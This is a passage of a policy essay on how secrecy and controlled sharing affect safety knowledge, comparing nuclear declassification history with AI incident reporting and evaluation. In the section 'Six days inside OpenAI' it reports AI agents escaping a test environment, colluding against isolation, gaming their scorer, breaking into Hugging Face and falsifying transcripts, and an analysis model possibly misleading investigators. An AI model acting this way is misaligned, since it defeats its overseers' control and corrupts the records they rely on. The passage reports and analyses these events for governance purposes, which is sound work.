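In the early 1980s Livermore was developing a laser that would use the X-rays from a nuclear explosion to destroy missiles. In underground tests, instruments with beryllium mirrors seemed to show a bright beam. Los Alamos physicists tried a similar experiment in 1984 and doubted the readings. Contaminated beryllium could glow when the explosion heated it, so the instruments might be measuring this glow as well as the laser. Some Livermore staff had similar worries. A test with redesigned instruments in December 1985 showed a much dimmer beam.

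An academic physicist without a clearance could not have found this fault, because the details of the instruments were secret. But the correction was slow to reach officials. Los Alamos could challenge the measurements but had no control over which letters the White House received. In December 1983 Edward Teller, Livermore's most famous physicist, had told President Reagan's science adviser that the project was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons program, thought this badly misleading and drafted a letter correcting it, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. Woodruff resigned from his post in 1985.

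Mutual review became more important after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Scientists could no longer settle a dispute by exploding a weapon, so the laboratories made reviews of each other's work part of the annual assessment of the stockpile. They have separate design teams and computer codes, which helps them catch different errors. But they share a sponsor, and both would probably lose money if the country decided it needed fewer weapons.

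An AI project could copy this arrangement only if it kept two teams that were each able to train a frontier model.

### Anthropic and the nuclear weapons agency

Experts from the NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. Anthropic's engineers could not have judged some of the answers, because they would have needed to know the nuclear secrets to recognize them.

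Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes how a year of testing produced a list of warning signs that a conversation might concern nuclear weapons development. Anthropic could use the list outside that environment, and used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts e-mail. The classifier is supposed to stop someone who wants to build a bomb without blocking a student of nuclear engineering.

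Because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate artificial test cases (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the nuclear weapons queries and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were right.

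If every prompt in the test was either dangerous or harmless, all the classifier's errors were missed dangerous prompts. These made up 5.2 percent of the dangerous prompts and 3.8 percent of the whole test, so about 73 percent of the prompts were dangerous (3.8 ÷ 5.2). In a test of 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in eleven chance of raising no false alarms on 80 of them. In ordinary use, where nearly all conversations are harmless, the same error rate would produce 30,000 false alarms in every million harmless conversations about nuclear subjects.

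Outsiders can't check whether the warning signs are the right ones or how closely the artificial test prompts resemble what a real weapons builder would ask. The NNSA supplied both the prompts and the list behind the classifier, so a danger it overlooked could be missing from both. Neither side has published what the testers learned about Claude's nuclear knowledge.

Unlike most classified reviews, the partnership still produced a working safeguard. Anthropic promised to share its approach with an industry body so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. Those developers would learn how to work with the agency, but researchers would learn little about why a model gives dangerous answers or how to change its training.

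### A proposal for independent assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps set the classified threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) that nobody outside the process could catch a mistake. A mistake could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

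Liu proposed giving the testing to federally funded research and development centres, nonprofit or university-run institutions that work mainly for the government. Her four candidates included MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have cleared staff and secure buildings, so they could avoid most of the delays that would stop a university group. Their contracts restrict outside work, and AI companies would not pay them for the assessments.

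A centre would test each model against the classified benchmarks and report that it exceeded the threshold, that it fell short, or that the result was undetermined. The report would explain the methods and their limitations, and the NSA's director would make the final decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), which reprints the proposal, estimates a cost of $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. At 15 to 30 evaluations a year, each would then cost about $0.7 million to $3.3 million.

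The plan would probably catch errors in how officials ran a test or read its results. It is much less likely to catch a bad benchmark, because the agencies would still write the benchmarks and the centres would only apply them. If a benchmark omitted an important kind of cyber attack, a centre could apply it correctly and still pass a dangerous model. Letting the assessors criticize the benchmarks would fix this without publishing any test questions.

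The assessors would also be less independent of the government than of the companies. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, would pay for the work, and the NSA sponsors one of the four candidates, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. JASON's experience suggests that a reviewer could lose its contract if its sponsor lost interest. Liu acknowledged that the centres would not be perfectly insulated but thought they would be a significant improvement on a system in which the NSA checks its own work.

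She considered CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, but thought it had too little money to run enough evaluations in 30 days. Her plan would produce a classified report, with no version for the public or other researchers.

### What gets back out

Cleared reviewers help with some of the ways in which secrecy loses knowledge much more than with others.

| Where knowledge gets lost | What cleared reviewers can do | What limits them |
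|---|---|---|
| Between compartments | Connect facts that separate teams hold | They must have access to every relevant compartment |
| Between specialists and decision-makers | Give officials a second technical opinion | Officials can ignore it, or managers can hold it back |
| Between the secret program and outside researchers | Bring in expertise and criticism | Other researchers learn little unless the reviewers can publish |
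| Between one generation of workers and the next | Remember earlier findings and ask what happened to them | The panel must survive changes of sponsor |

Reviewers in a cleared channel also have to be chosen before anyone knows who will spot the mistake. GCHQ had the same problem with public-key encryption, when it could look for a method only among its own staff. A panel of 30 excellent AI researchers could criticize the invented laboratory's experiment, but an unknown graduate student who could explain it better would never see it.

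An agency could recover some of that benefit by requiring the reviewers, in their contract, to write an unclassified report by a fixed date. The agency could remove secrets from the report but would have to show where it had done so. In the invented case, the public version could give the warning and the remedy, and state how confident the reviewers were, without explaining how to fool testers. JASON's summary on plutonium pits similarly gave its conclusion without the weapon designs, though its subject was more sensitive.

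Agencies could do the same for the tests under Executive Order 14409. One proposal, in Tech Policy Press, is to keep the benchmarks classified but publish a simpler measure of capability, so that developers would know when to expect a review. But as Hickok pointed out in Tech Policy Press, the order does not even require an unclassified summary for Congress. The agencies could publish one voluntarily, but an official who does so risks blame for revealing too much, so Congress would probably have to require it.

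## Can sensitive findings be shared without classifying them?

Controlled sharing does not require clearances or secure buildings, so a company can use it to warn people who cannot receive classified information. But companies have mostly decided for themselves what to share, and outsiders have had little way to check what the companies left out.

### Between publishing and classifying

The hypothetical laboratory could hold back its finding about deceptive models for a few months while other developers changed their training. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The deadline is credible because the team needs nobody's permission to publish. But if nobody had found a way to stop the deception by the deadline, the laboratory would have to publish its finding without a fix or keep extending the delay.

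A laboratory could also publish a warning without the details needed to reproduce the problem, send those details to a few named recipients, let outsiders query the faulty model on the laboratory's own computers, or report the finding to a body that companies trust.

| Method | Who decides | Who receives the finding | What enforces the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The finder, usually after talking to the maker | Everyone, after a set period | The finder's freedom to publish when time runs out |
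| Redaction | The authors and their publisher, sometimes on official advice | Everyone gets the conclusion, but few or none get the method | The authors' restraint |
| Named recipients | The company that holds the finding | Members of a group | A contract, and the threat of exclusion |
| Access to a system without its weights | The developer | Users or evaluators it approves | Technical limits, a contract, and the developer's power to end access |
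| Report to a trusted body | The company, or a legislature that makes reporting compulsory | A regulator or a neutral office | Fines if a law requires the report, otherwise trust |

Developers have given people access to models without sharing the weights mainly to help those who defend computer networks. In 2026, Anthropic held back the general release of its Mythos model and gave selected defenders controlled access through Project Glasswing. Executive Order 14409 encourages similar access for selected partners. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to review a model before they got it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, thought that shortening this to 30 calendar days would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

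A partner can use the model to find weaknesses in its own network but cannot keep a copy. This access is enough for testing defences, but interpretability researchers would also need the developer to run their analysis on its own machines and send back the results. Access can also end abruptly, as it did in June, when the government's export controls led Anthropic to disable Mythos for everyone.

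### What happened to the H5N1 papers

The best-known attempt at redaction involved research on H5N1 bird flu. In 2011 two teams with American government funding altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent his to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Both papers identified mutations that might make it spread more easily.

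The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board advised the authors and journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could not enforce this advice. *Science* was willing to consider leaving out the details if the government produced a plan for giving them to responsible scientists who asked.

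The government never built that channel. Laboratories that monitored bird flu, many of them in Asia and the Middle East, wanted the list of mutations so they could look for them in wild viruses. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and stop the recipients from passing the details on. American law created further problems, because people could request federal agencies' documents under the Freedom of Information Act, and export controls, which exempt published research, might apply to withheld details.

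In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, mostly influenza specialists, who preferred publishing the full papers later to publishing partial ones quickly. The biosecurity board met again in March to consider revised versions. Fouchier had made it clearer that ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the six, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, after the Dutch government had granted Fouchier an export licence.

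The board changed its advice partly because of new information, so the missing channel does not fully explain the change. But without the channel, redaction would have hidden the mutations from the people watching for them as well as from potential attackers. Officials were trying to design the channel far too late, when two finished papers were already waiting.

A warning about AI training would be easier to distribute in one respect, because only a few companies build frontier models and a laboratory could send each of them the full method within a day. Sharing it with universities and foreign institutes would raise the same questions as the influenza papers did, and someone would have to settle those questions before the finding arrived.

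### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

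The agreement covers information about weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with weapons and hacking. A company may use what it receives only to make AI safer or more secure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and doing safety research.

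The hypothetical laboratory's warning would probably qualify as a weakness, and other members could use it to change how they train their models. The limits on use would be harder to apply if the remedy also made models more capable, because a rival's engineers could hardly adopt the safer method without also improving performance.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and better safety procedures. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop test data and guidance for handling questions about biology and hacking whose purpose could be harmless or harmful. By May the Forum claimed "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

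That is encouraging, but it comes from the organization that runs the scheme, and it does not give the number of findings shared or an example of one company fixing a fault after a warning from another. An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The same writer thought a company's lawyers and press officers might let it share an embarrassing result with rivals even if they would not let it publish the result. If so, companies could use the Forum to share findings they would otherwise keep to themselves.

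### Exchanges run by the government

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banking, electricity and other industries already have such centres, where members warn one another about attacks. The AI centre was meant to share AI security warnings among operators of critical infrastructure. It had apparently not opened by December 2026.

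Executive Order 14409 created a different body, an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse under the Treasury. Its job is to keep companies and agencies from searching for the same software flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and coordinate repairs, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). AI models can now find so many flaws that sorting them has become a large task. Much of the affected software is open source, and the volunteers who maintain it may lack the time or money to fix the flaws.

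The White House launched the clearinghouse in July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle. Officials described the participants as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies but would not name them (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). The administration does not appear to have published any results since. Senator Mark Warner had warned that a purely voluntary scheme would put banks and national security at risk. The Congressional Research Service was also concerned that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that a central store of sensitive model details and threat data would be an attractive target.

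Gold Eagle deals with software flaws, which someone can usually patch. Its procedures would not fit a discovery that a training method teaches models to deceive.

Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposed an AI threat fusion centre that would cover more than hacking. A fusion centre is a place where people from different organizations combine what they know about a threat. Hersman was most concerned about biological weapons, because government and industry had no established way to share information about AI's role in them. Companies know what their models can do, while the government's evidence about who wants to misuse them is highly classified. She called the dispute over Mythos a "pickup game" because the two sides had no shared facts and made up the rules as they went. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has also proposed a single federal collection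 point for information about AI risks.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, thought that improving existing channels would be faster than building new institutions. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he told a House subcommittee that many developers already had voluntary arrangements with the government. He runs one of the existing channels, so he has an interest in favouring them, but the record of fusion centres gives his view some support. The United States set up dozens of these centres after the 2001 attacks to share information about terrorism. In 2012 Senate investigators found that the centres' reports were often poor or late, and that many had nothing to do with terrorism.

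A fusion centre for AI would also need cleared staff to handle the government's intelligence. Companies could afford to supply them, but most university groups could not.

### Incident reports that stay confidential

Voluntary schemes depend on companies' willingness to report, but California has made some reports compulsory. Since January 2026, developers of frontier models have had to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline.

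California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A developer that discovered deception in a deliberate experiment would therefore not have to report it, and would have to report the same behaviour in ordinary use only if it judged the risk serious enough.

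The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries each year, beginning in 2027. These could show that a type of failure is becoming common, but other developers are less likely to learn from them how to avoid it, since details of the training might identify the company where it happened.

Federal officials have been inconsistent about whether reporting AI incidents is voluntary. On 16 October 2026 three agencies published voluntary practices that ask companies to share control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and to tell the public what they can as early as feasible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The next day Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, discussed mandatory reporting. He cited Anthropic's AI agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through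 a State Department website during testing (MeriTalk (2026)). The Force also called reporting a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how officials would check compliance or punish a company that did not report.

Even a firm duty to report an incident would not determine who else learns about it. CAISSI stopped publishing its own assessments in June, so others might never learn of a near-miss that a company reported to it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues generally favoured public disclosure instead, because it would let outside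 scientists work on the problems too. They accepted that some especially sensitive information should go only to the government.

A regulator that received a confidential report could warn other developers at once and publish an account after they had repaired the fault, but the law would have to require it to do both.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The fullest test of controlled sharing so far followed an attack in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risks, would assess the models' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood began work at OpenAI's offices that evening.

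METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the researchers could use in their inquiry. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they read dated from 7 July or later. The seven agreed questions covered the models involved, their instructions, what the agents did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions.

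| Material | Access |
|---|---|
| Messages between agents | A copy of more than 70,000 messages and files |
| Records of each agent's actions and reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI said were unredacted |
| The main model involved | None, because OpenAI had shut it down and barred its own researchers from using it |
| OpenAI's computer systems | No direct access, but staff supplied some further data on request |
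| Staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Time | Six days over three visits |

OpenAI originally offered the investigators two days. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators warned that these were incomplete, and on the third visit they received nearly 1,200, selected by a much simpler search. Cotra said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. The extra visits depended on OpenAI's goodwill, and without them the team would have published a less accurate report.

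The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate despite being meant to work in isolation, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. The agents looked for ways to trick the program that scored them, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal answers. The agents had also made small falsifications in at least 7 percent of the transcripts, which would be useful to know for any developer that relies on such records to supervise its agents.

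The researchers could not read everything, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it. A small share of the attacking agents had run on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to accept the agents' own view of what they were doing, and the researchers could not rule out that it had sometimes misled them deliberately. With months instead of days, people could have checked much more of its work.

OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public from METR's public report, except the description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how the main model was trained and used. METR said that, except where its report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing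 else important to its conclusions. Readers can't check that statement, but the people who made it saw the removed material.

METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It stood by its conclusions, but admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator who depends on invitations will always face this pressure, even if the company never mentions it.

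The inquiry's most serious limitation was its scope. It did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. It also left out the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, thought that intrusion probably revealed more about the severity of the incident, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own 38-page report covered the full two months in less depth. Other developers therefore learned much about what the agents did but little about how to avoid training similar ones.

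The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a more demanding standard that METR proposed in July. Independent researchers would lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and would be able to run the models involved and study the training data.

The agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November meet part of that standard. One assessor, Apollo Research, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, OpenAI may ask for cuts to protect confidential information but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report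 that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

OpenAI still chooses which staff Apollo may interview and can withhold material for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The rule against cutting unfavourable findings improves on the summer's terms, but it protects only findings based on what the assessors get to see.

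### Why a company might keep quiet

A company that shares information about a safety failure may help someone sue it. ITPro reported that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if they expect penalties or lawsuits, or if telling a rival about a problem automatically obliges them to report it to a regulator. This is a reason to protect the act of sharing, but protecting the company from responsibility for the harm itself would be a much larger concession.

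Antitrust law is another worry, because it restricts agreements between competitors. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break it. Sharing a warning about a training method looks similar. But if the companies then agreed not to use the method, or to delay their next models, they would be closer to the kind of agreement that antitrust officials investigate. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Until companies get that guidance, cautious lawyers are likely to advise them to share less than the law allows.

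He also wanted to know when the public could demand information that companies had voluntarily given the government. The exemption for confidential business information helps, but a company cannot be certain that a court will apply it.

Cybersecurity has a partial solution in a 2015 federal law. The law shields companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share technical signs of an attack, and exempts what they give the government from public-records requests. Congress let it lapse in October 2025, then revived it temporarily. It would probably not cover the invented laboratory's finding, because that finding concerns how a model learns, not an attack on a computer.

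Legal protection would not solve the problem of free riding. Suppose each of the Forum's six members has one finding. A company that shares its finding loses 3 units in staff time and competitive advantage, and each of the other five gains 1 unit. If everyone shares, each company gains 5 units and loses 3. A company that keeps quiet while the others share gains 5 and loses nothing, so each has a reason to hold back, even though all would do better if everyone shared than if no one did. The members could expel a company that never contributed, but they cannot tell whether it is hiding a finding or has none.

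Independent evaluators who work inside several companies could make findings harder to hide. METR compared four developers' internal models for a report in May 2026, and by October it was also investigating incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. An evaluator that found the same fault at two companies could tell both, if its contracts allowed it.

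### Recipients and end dates

Like cleared panels, private channels leave out many people who might spot a mistake. The Forum plans to extend its agreement to other frontier developers first and is exploring some sharing with governments. Universities are not part of the agreement. Foreign institutes depend on separate arrangements, which Washington can disrupt, as Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2026.

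Giving every qualified researcher access to a dangerous method would defeat the purpose of restricting it, as it would have with the influenza papers. A company could instead appoint a few outside groups in advance, from different countries and schools of thought, to try to reproduce restricted results. It could publish their conclusions even when it withheld the method. This would expose the results to some outside challenge but slightly increase the risk of leaks.

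Informal secrecy can also last longer than intended. In January 2012 the influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in their experiments, and it lasted a year. The order to CAISI to stop publishing was also supposed to be temporary. Classified documents at least carry a date or event for their release. The Forum has described what members may share and how they may use it, but not when a shared finding should become public.

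A company could set that date when it first restricts the finding. The invented laboratory might send its recipe to other developers immediately and promise to publish it in six months unless an outside reviewer agreed that it was still dangerous. The laboratory would have to justify each extension to the reviewer.

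## Can declassification return the knowledge in time?

If an agency classified the hypothetical laboratory's finding about deceptive models, the laboratory could not decide when to publish it. Outsiders would have to wait for an official release date, request the document, or hope that a senior official chose to release it. These routes are usually slow, but governments have sometimes released technical secrets within months when their leaders wanted to.

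### Dates, requests and discretion

Under Obama's order, the official who classifies a record sets a date for its release, by default ten years away. If a record of permanent historical value is still classified when it turns 25, it is declassified automatically at the end of that year, even if nobody has reviewed it. Agencies can exempt nine kinds of information, including information that would expose current vulnerabilities, weaken American codes or help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Most exempted records are declassified at 50 years, but some can stay secret for 75 years or longer. The NSA is one of the few agencies that may keep some information secret beyond 75 years, according to a list from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2026).

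Agencies have often missed the dates set for declassification. David's *Can We Finally See Those Records?* describes a history of postponed deadlines and new exemptions since President Clinton introduced automatic release in 1995. Even after a record loses its classification, someone may have to check it for other sensitive information before the public can read it. The National Archives' *NARA and Declassification* lists American position papers at the United Nations from 1962 to 1973 among the highlights of one 2026 release.

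Anyone who can describe a classified document well enough for an agency to find it can usually request a declassification review. The agency has a year to make its first decision and 180 days to decide an appeal. The requester can then appeal to an interagency panel, whose decisions only the president can overturn. In August 2026 the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, according to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). More than half had reached the panel because an agency missed a deadline.

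According to ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), the panel decided only 14 such appeals in the 2024 fiscal year. At that rate it would need about 85 years to decide the appeals it already has. It also closed 44 appeals without a ruling, and if it kept up both rates it could clear the backlog in about 21 years, provided no new appeals arrived. But when it does decide an appeal, it often disagrees with the agency. It released 20 of the 33 documents in those 14 appeals in full and another six in part.

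New rules let the panel settle similar appeals together and return unanswered requests to the agencies. But ISOO (2026) gives an agency that did not answer a request for a year another year to answer it. A researcher who asked for the deception finding could therefore wait more than two years for a first decision.

This procedure excludes some people and documents. Requests to intelligence agencies, including the NSA, must come from American citizens or permanent residents, so a foreign university could not ask for the NSA's test results. Obama also excluded information produced by the sitting president's White House staff and the committees that president appoints. Any classified papers of the Super Intelligence Force would therefore probably be exempt while Trump remained in office.

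The third route lets an agency head release information that still meets the standard for classification if the public interest outweighs the likely damage, but Obama described such cases as exceptional and gave outsiders no right to enforce the provision in court. Congress can also pass a law ordering a review and release, as the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* explains.

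Political attention does not guarantee quick declassification. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) urged the release of the 9/11 Commission's 7,000-word summary of presidential intelligence briefings on al-Qaeda and related subjects. The summary was still classified more than two decades after the attacks, against the commission's wishes.

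Software may reduce the backlog. By June 2024 the State Department had used AI to help review 450,000 diplomatic cables. But faster review would not help much if nobody has to review a finding for ten years.

### Why nuclear secrets have no release date

None of these dates apply to Restricted Data. Energy Department regulations prohibit automatic declassification of documents that contain it. The Atomic Energy Act requires officials to keep the data under continuous review and release what can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security".

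The difference is justified because an old bomb design could still help a country that has never built a bomb. Age is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the information is. The rule also slows the release of other records, because reviewers have to check old files for nuclear information that someone failed to mark. The National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions* includes a law requiring the energy secretary to report every quarter on any nuclear information released by mistake.

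Congress intended nuclear science to continue, and the CIA's *Excerpts from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as Amended* includes a policy of encouraging the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" that progress requires. Three large releases show how officials acted on that idea when they had a reason to hurry.

### The Smyth Report and the Tolman Committee

The government published its account of the Manhattan Project on 12 August 1945, six days after it bombed Hiroshima. It could publish so quickly because General Groves had commissioned the account from Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, in 1944, while the project was still secret. Groves wanted to satisfy public curiosity and give thousands of scientists a clear limit on what they could discuss. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had doubts about releasing the account, but President Truman approved its release on 9 August.

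Groves's advisers had given Smyth rules for what to include. A fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to be widely known, easy for experts to deduce, of no real importance to making bombs, or something that about 15 competent scientists in a good college laboratory could discover within a year. Smyth therefore described a great deal of physics but left out implosion.

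The rules did not prevent every mistake. The first edition mentioned that the products of fission could poison a reactor by absorbing neutrons and stopping the chain reaction. The publishers removed the passage from the next edition, but Soviet translators compared the two editions and noticed the deletion.

In November 1945 Groves asked a committee under the physicist Richard Tolman what else the government could release. Its seven members included Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. Their full report, in February 1946, sorted information into what to release at once, release later and keep secret. They thought secrecy might help for a few years, but the country would be stronger in two decades if science were completely open. By that spring officials had a guide based on the committee's work.

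### Reactors in 1955, fusion in 1958

President Eisenhower proposed international cooperation on civilian nuclear power in December 1953. Twenty months later, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then controlled American nuclear secrets, released a large amount of reactor data for a United Nations conference in Geneva. It coordinated the release with Britain and Canada. Eisenhower wanted to show that American intentions were peaceful, and American companies wanted to sell reactors. Soviet scientists also presented previously secret measurements, and both sides could see that they had closely matching figures for how readily uranium and plutonium split.

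Openness had a drawback, because countries also published methods of separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, and India later used such a method to obtain the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test.

Fusion research took longer to declassify. Since 1951 the AEC had been funding secret work on controlled fusion, which tries to produce energy by joining light nuclei. Officials thought a fusion machine might also make material for bombs. In April 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov visited Harwell, Britain's nuclear research centre, and openly described his country's experiments. American and British officials lifted most of their restrictions over the next two years and declassified the field just before a second Geneva conference in September 1958. By then they knew Soviet scientists were working on the same ideas, and nobody was close to a working reactor.

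The release allowed scientists to check one another's claims. In 1968 Soviet researchers reported unusually high temperatures in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak, and many Western physicists doubted them. A British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the temperatures in 1969. American laboratories soon began building tokamaks.

### Publishing safety knowledge on purpose

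Segrè and Feynman had gone to Oak Ridge because of fears of accidental chain reactions, and those fears eventually led to public handbooks. In 1956 specialists from several American nuclear sites completed a guide to handling uranium and plutonium safely. The first edition was classified, but the government issued an unclassified one the following year. Factory engineers could then look up safe amounts and container shapes without learning how to design a weapon.

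Accident reports took much longer to cross the border. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (2000), by three American and three Russian specialists, describes 22 accidents in plants that processed nuclear material, 13 of them in the Soviet Union or Russia. The earliest occurred in 1953, 47 years before this joint account. All but one of the 22 involved liquids, the danger that the Oak Ridge chemists had not known about. Sharing the reports earlier might have prevented some accidents, but both countries kept having them after their own experts understood the hazard.

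American officials argued for decades over how much to tell other countries about permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. McNaughton gave his speech about the idea only six months after President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe.

Sharing the locks themselves was much harder. After the 2001 attacks, the Bush administration considered giving the technology to Pakistan. The New York Times reported in November 2007 that officials had decided against it for legal reasons but had spent almost $100 million on other help to secure Pakistan's arsenal. Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain hidden switches. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, told the newspaper that any country with nuclear weapons should get help with the locks, because preventing unauthorized use mattered most. A lock built into a weapon can reveal how the weapon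 works, but keeping the lock secret leaves other countries' weapons easier to misuse.

### How far AI moves while a secret waits

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days since 2019. In May the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time. Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the recent doubling time, though these figures come mainly from software tasks, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

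At that rate, the length of tasks that models can handle doubles three times during a one-year delay, an eightfold increase. The increase would be about seventeenfold under METR's fastest estimate and nearly fourfold under its slowest.

| Release | Delay measured from | Delay | Doublings at one every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth Report | The bombing of Hiroshima | 6 days | Less than 0.1 |
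| Tolman Committee's full report | Groves's request | 3 months | About 0.75 |
| McNaughton's speech on locks | Kennedy's order | 6 months | 1.5 |
| Nuclear safety guide | The classified edition | About 1 year | About 3 |
| Review on request, if the agency meets both deadlines | The request | Up to 18 months | 4.5 |
| Geneva reactor data | Eisenhower's proposal | 20 months | 5 |
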